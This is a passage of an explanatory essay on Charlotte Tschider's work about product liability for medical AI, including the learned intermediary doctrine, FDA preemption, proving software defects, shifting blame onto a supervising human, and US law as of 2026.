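The patient might instead complain that nobody warned them about the AI. The maker can then use the learned intermediary doctrine. Under this rule, which most states recognize, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. Courts give three main reasons: the doctor can judge the risk for a particular patient, the maker has no good way to reach patients, and direct warnings could interfere with the doctor-patient relationship.

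In 2021, Tschider described the doctrine as preventing patients from bringing claims about warnings. That is too strong, because a patient can still win by showing that the maker's warning to the doctor was inadequate. If the pump had premarket approval, though, the FDA also approved its label, so preemption is again an obstacle to a claim that the label should have included more.

In that article she mostly set warning claims aside because appeals courts tended to dismiss them. But she had already identified the weakness in applying the doctrine to AI. A doctor may understand insulin very well and still not know that the software performs badly for people who exercise at night, and the maker can't put that risk on a label if it doesn't know either.

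This became a main subject of *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries* (2025). In its abstract, Tschider describes a trend toward FDA intervention that is less rigorous and lacks expert knowledge of AI. She argues that courts make things worse for patients when they rely on both the FDA's judgment and the doctor's expertise. In the pump case, a judge might assume the FDA had dealt with the design and the doctor with the remaining risk, when neither understood the software. She proposes that courts consider how much discretion the FDA had in its process, rather than assume the process was adequate.

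The 2021 article concentrated on whether premarket approval bars a claim. The 2025 article gives a much larger role to the doctor's supposed expertise, which can also obstruct claims by patients whose devices had only 510(k) clearance.

Warning patients directly would probably make them no safer because, as Tschider argues, patients and doctors are both badly placed to understand these risks. The doctor's ignorance is a better reason to let patients challenge the design than to warn them directly.

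### Proving the defect

In 2021 Tschider left open whether a patient who got past preemption could win. In 2024 she took up that question for AI in general, not only medical devices, and found more obstacles.

One question is whether AI counts as a product. Courts have often treated software as a service, which leaves an injured patient with an ordinary negligence claim. The patient then has to show that the company was careless and that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, which is difficult when AI does something nobody expected. Software inside a pump is more likely to count as part of a product than the same software running on a remote server. Tschider would apply product liability to both.

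The patient then has to show what was wrong with the pump. The easiest claim would be a manufacturing defect, since the maker can be liable even if it took every precaution. But such a defect traditionally means that one item differed from its design, and every copy of the pump's software may be identical. For a design defect, many courts require a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. A patient can hardly propose one without knowing how the AI works, and the company may protect that information as a trade secret.

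Tschider wants courts to relax these demands early in the case. They could let the patient rely on circumstantial evidence, as product liability law already allows for accidents that ordinarily happen only because of a defect. Pump records showing low glucose followed by a large dose of insulin should be enough to reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Courts could then demand the most information from whichever company made the design choices and controlled the software.

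This is probably her most practical proposal. It doesn't guarantee that the patient will win, because the maker could still show that a faulty sensor or a wrongly entered meal caused the dose. The patient may not need an explanation of the AI's reasoning. If the software is locked, an expert could run the same readings through it again and see what dose it recommends. Tschider made a similar point in an earlier article, "Beyond the 'Black Box'", where she questioned how useful explanations are and proposed a register that would host live algorithms for testing.

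### Blaming the person who was supervising

The maker has another defense. Its manual told the patient to check the pump and override a bad dose, and the patient was asleep.

Tschider uses the definition of a "human in the loop" from Crootof, Kaminski and Price's *Humans in the Loop*, which is a person involved in a particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. She argues that companies can use this person to deflect blame. Through contracts and manuals, they give the user the job of supervising the AI, and when it fails, they blame the user for not stopping it. Yet people tend to trust automated decisions and often lack the information or time to correct them.

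Her main example is Tesla, whose manuals tell drivers to stay alert and keep control while its driver-assistance software is on. She expected such instructions to defeat most lawsuits. In August 2025, however, a federal jury in Florida blamed both the driver and Tesla for a fatal Autopilot crash, finding Tesla one-third responsible even though the driver had admitted taking his eyes off the road. The victims were bystanders who had never agreed to Tesla's terms, so the verdict doesn't settle how far a contract can limit a user's own claims.

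Tschider argues that courts should refuse to enforce terms that shift liability for AI onto individuals. She would still allow sophisticated companies to divide the risk between themselves.

She also wants legislation, a bigger change from 2021, when she mainly asked courts to work within existing law. Companies would have to design AI to be safe even if nobody supervises it. They could rely on a human only if they had properly prepared that person for the job. Injured people could sue, with a lighter burden in proposing an alternative design. She models the rules partly on HIPAA, which sets security goals but leaves organizations some choice in how to meet them.

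In the proposal, Tschider rejects strict liability, under which a company could have to pay even if it had been careful. She also opposes a general licensing system for AI because it would burden start-ups, but she accepts prior approval for riskier products such as medical devices.

### The case against her

Bexis (2026), the pen name of a lawyer who represents drug and device makers, defended the learned intermediary doctrine in April by quoting a court. The court reasoned that general information from a manufacturer can't replace a doctor's knowledge of a particular patient, and that making every healthcare provider warn about every risk would "undermine the prescribing doctor's physician-patient relationship".

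This is a good argument for sending warnings through doctors. A patient who reads a long list of software risks might stop using a pump that is much safer than calculating doses by hand, and a doctor can put those risks in perspective. The argument is weaker for hidden flaws in AI, because a doctor can't put a risk in perspective without knowing about it.

Lawyers for industry see some difficulty here too. The law firm Winston & Strawn argues in *A New Intermediary* that drug makers can and should keep relying on the doctrine, but it separately discusses cases where AI replaces the physician. Some medical AI tools already let patients avoid speaking to a doctor, and if no doctor is involved, the usual reasons for the doctrine mostly don't apply.

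Another objection is that Tschider has picked the wrong priority because the more urgent problem is in malpractice law, which covers claims against doctors and other health professionals. Many AI tools only advise a doctor, who could face a claim either for following a recommendation that looks wrong or for ignoring it. Changing the preemption rules would not help that doctor. Tschider's proposals matter more for devices like the pump, which act before any doctor can step in.

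She also says little about what her proposals would cost. In 2021 she called the potential cost of lawsuits over AI devices "truly anyone's guess", and argued that other considerations might outweigh it. That may be right, but lawsuits can also harm patients by delaying a device that would have prevented more injuries than it caused. Without a rough estimate, it's hard to know how far courts should go in allowing these lawsuits.

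### US law in 2026

By 2026, courts and legislatures had adopted only parts of what Tschider wants. *Lohr* and *Riegel* still governed device claims, and most states kept the learned intermediary doctrine. Congress had not passed a general law on liability for AI.

Courts have moved somewhat toward her view that software can be a product. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead. That was an early ruling in one case, and it didn't involve a medical device.

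State legislators were more interested in how insurers and doctors use AI. Bar-Ilan University's *AI in Healthcare Needs More Than a Human in the Loop* describes a wave of state bills. Some would restrict AI in insurance claims or require disclosure of its use, and others would require a person to review any denial of coverage. Tschider's argument implies that this review would protect patients only if the reviewer had enough information and time to disagree with the AI.
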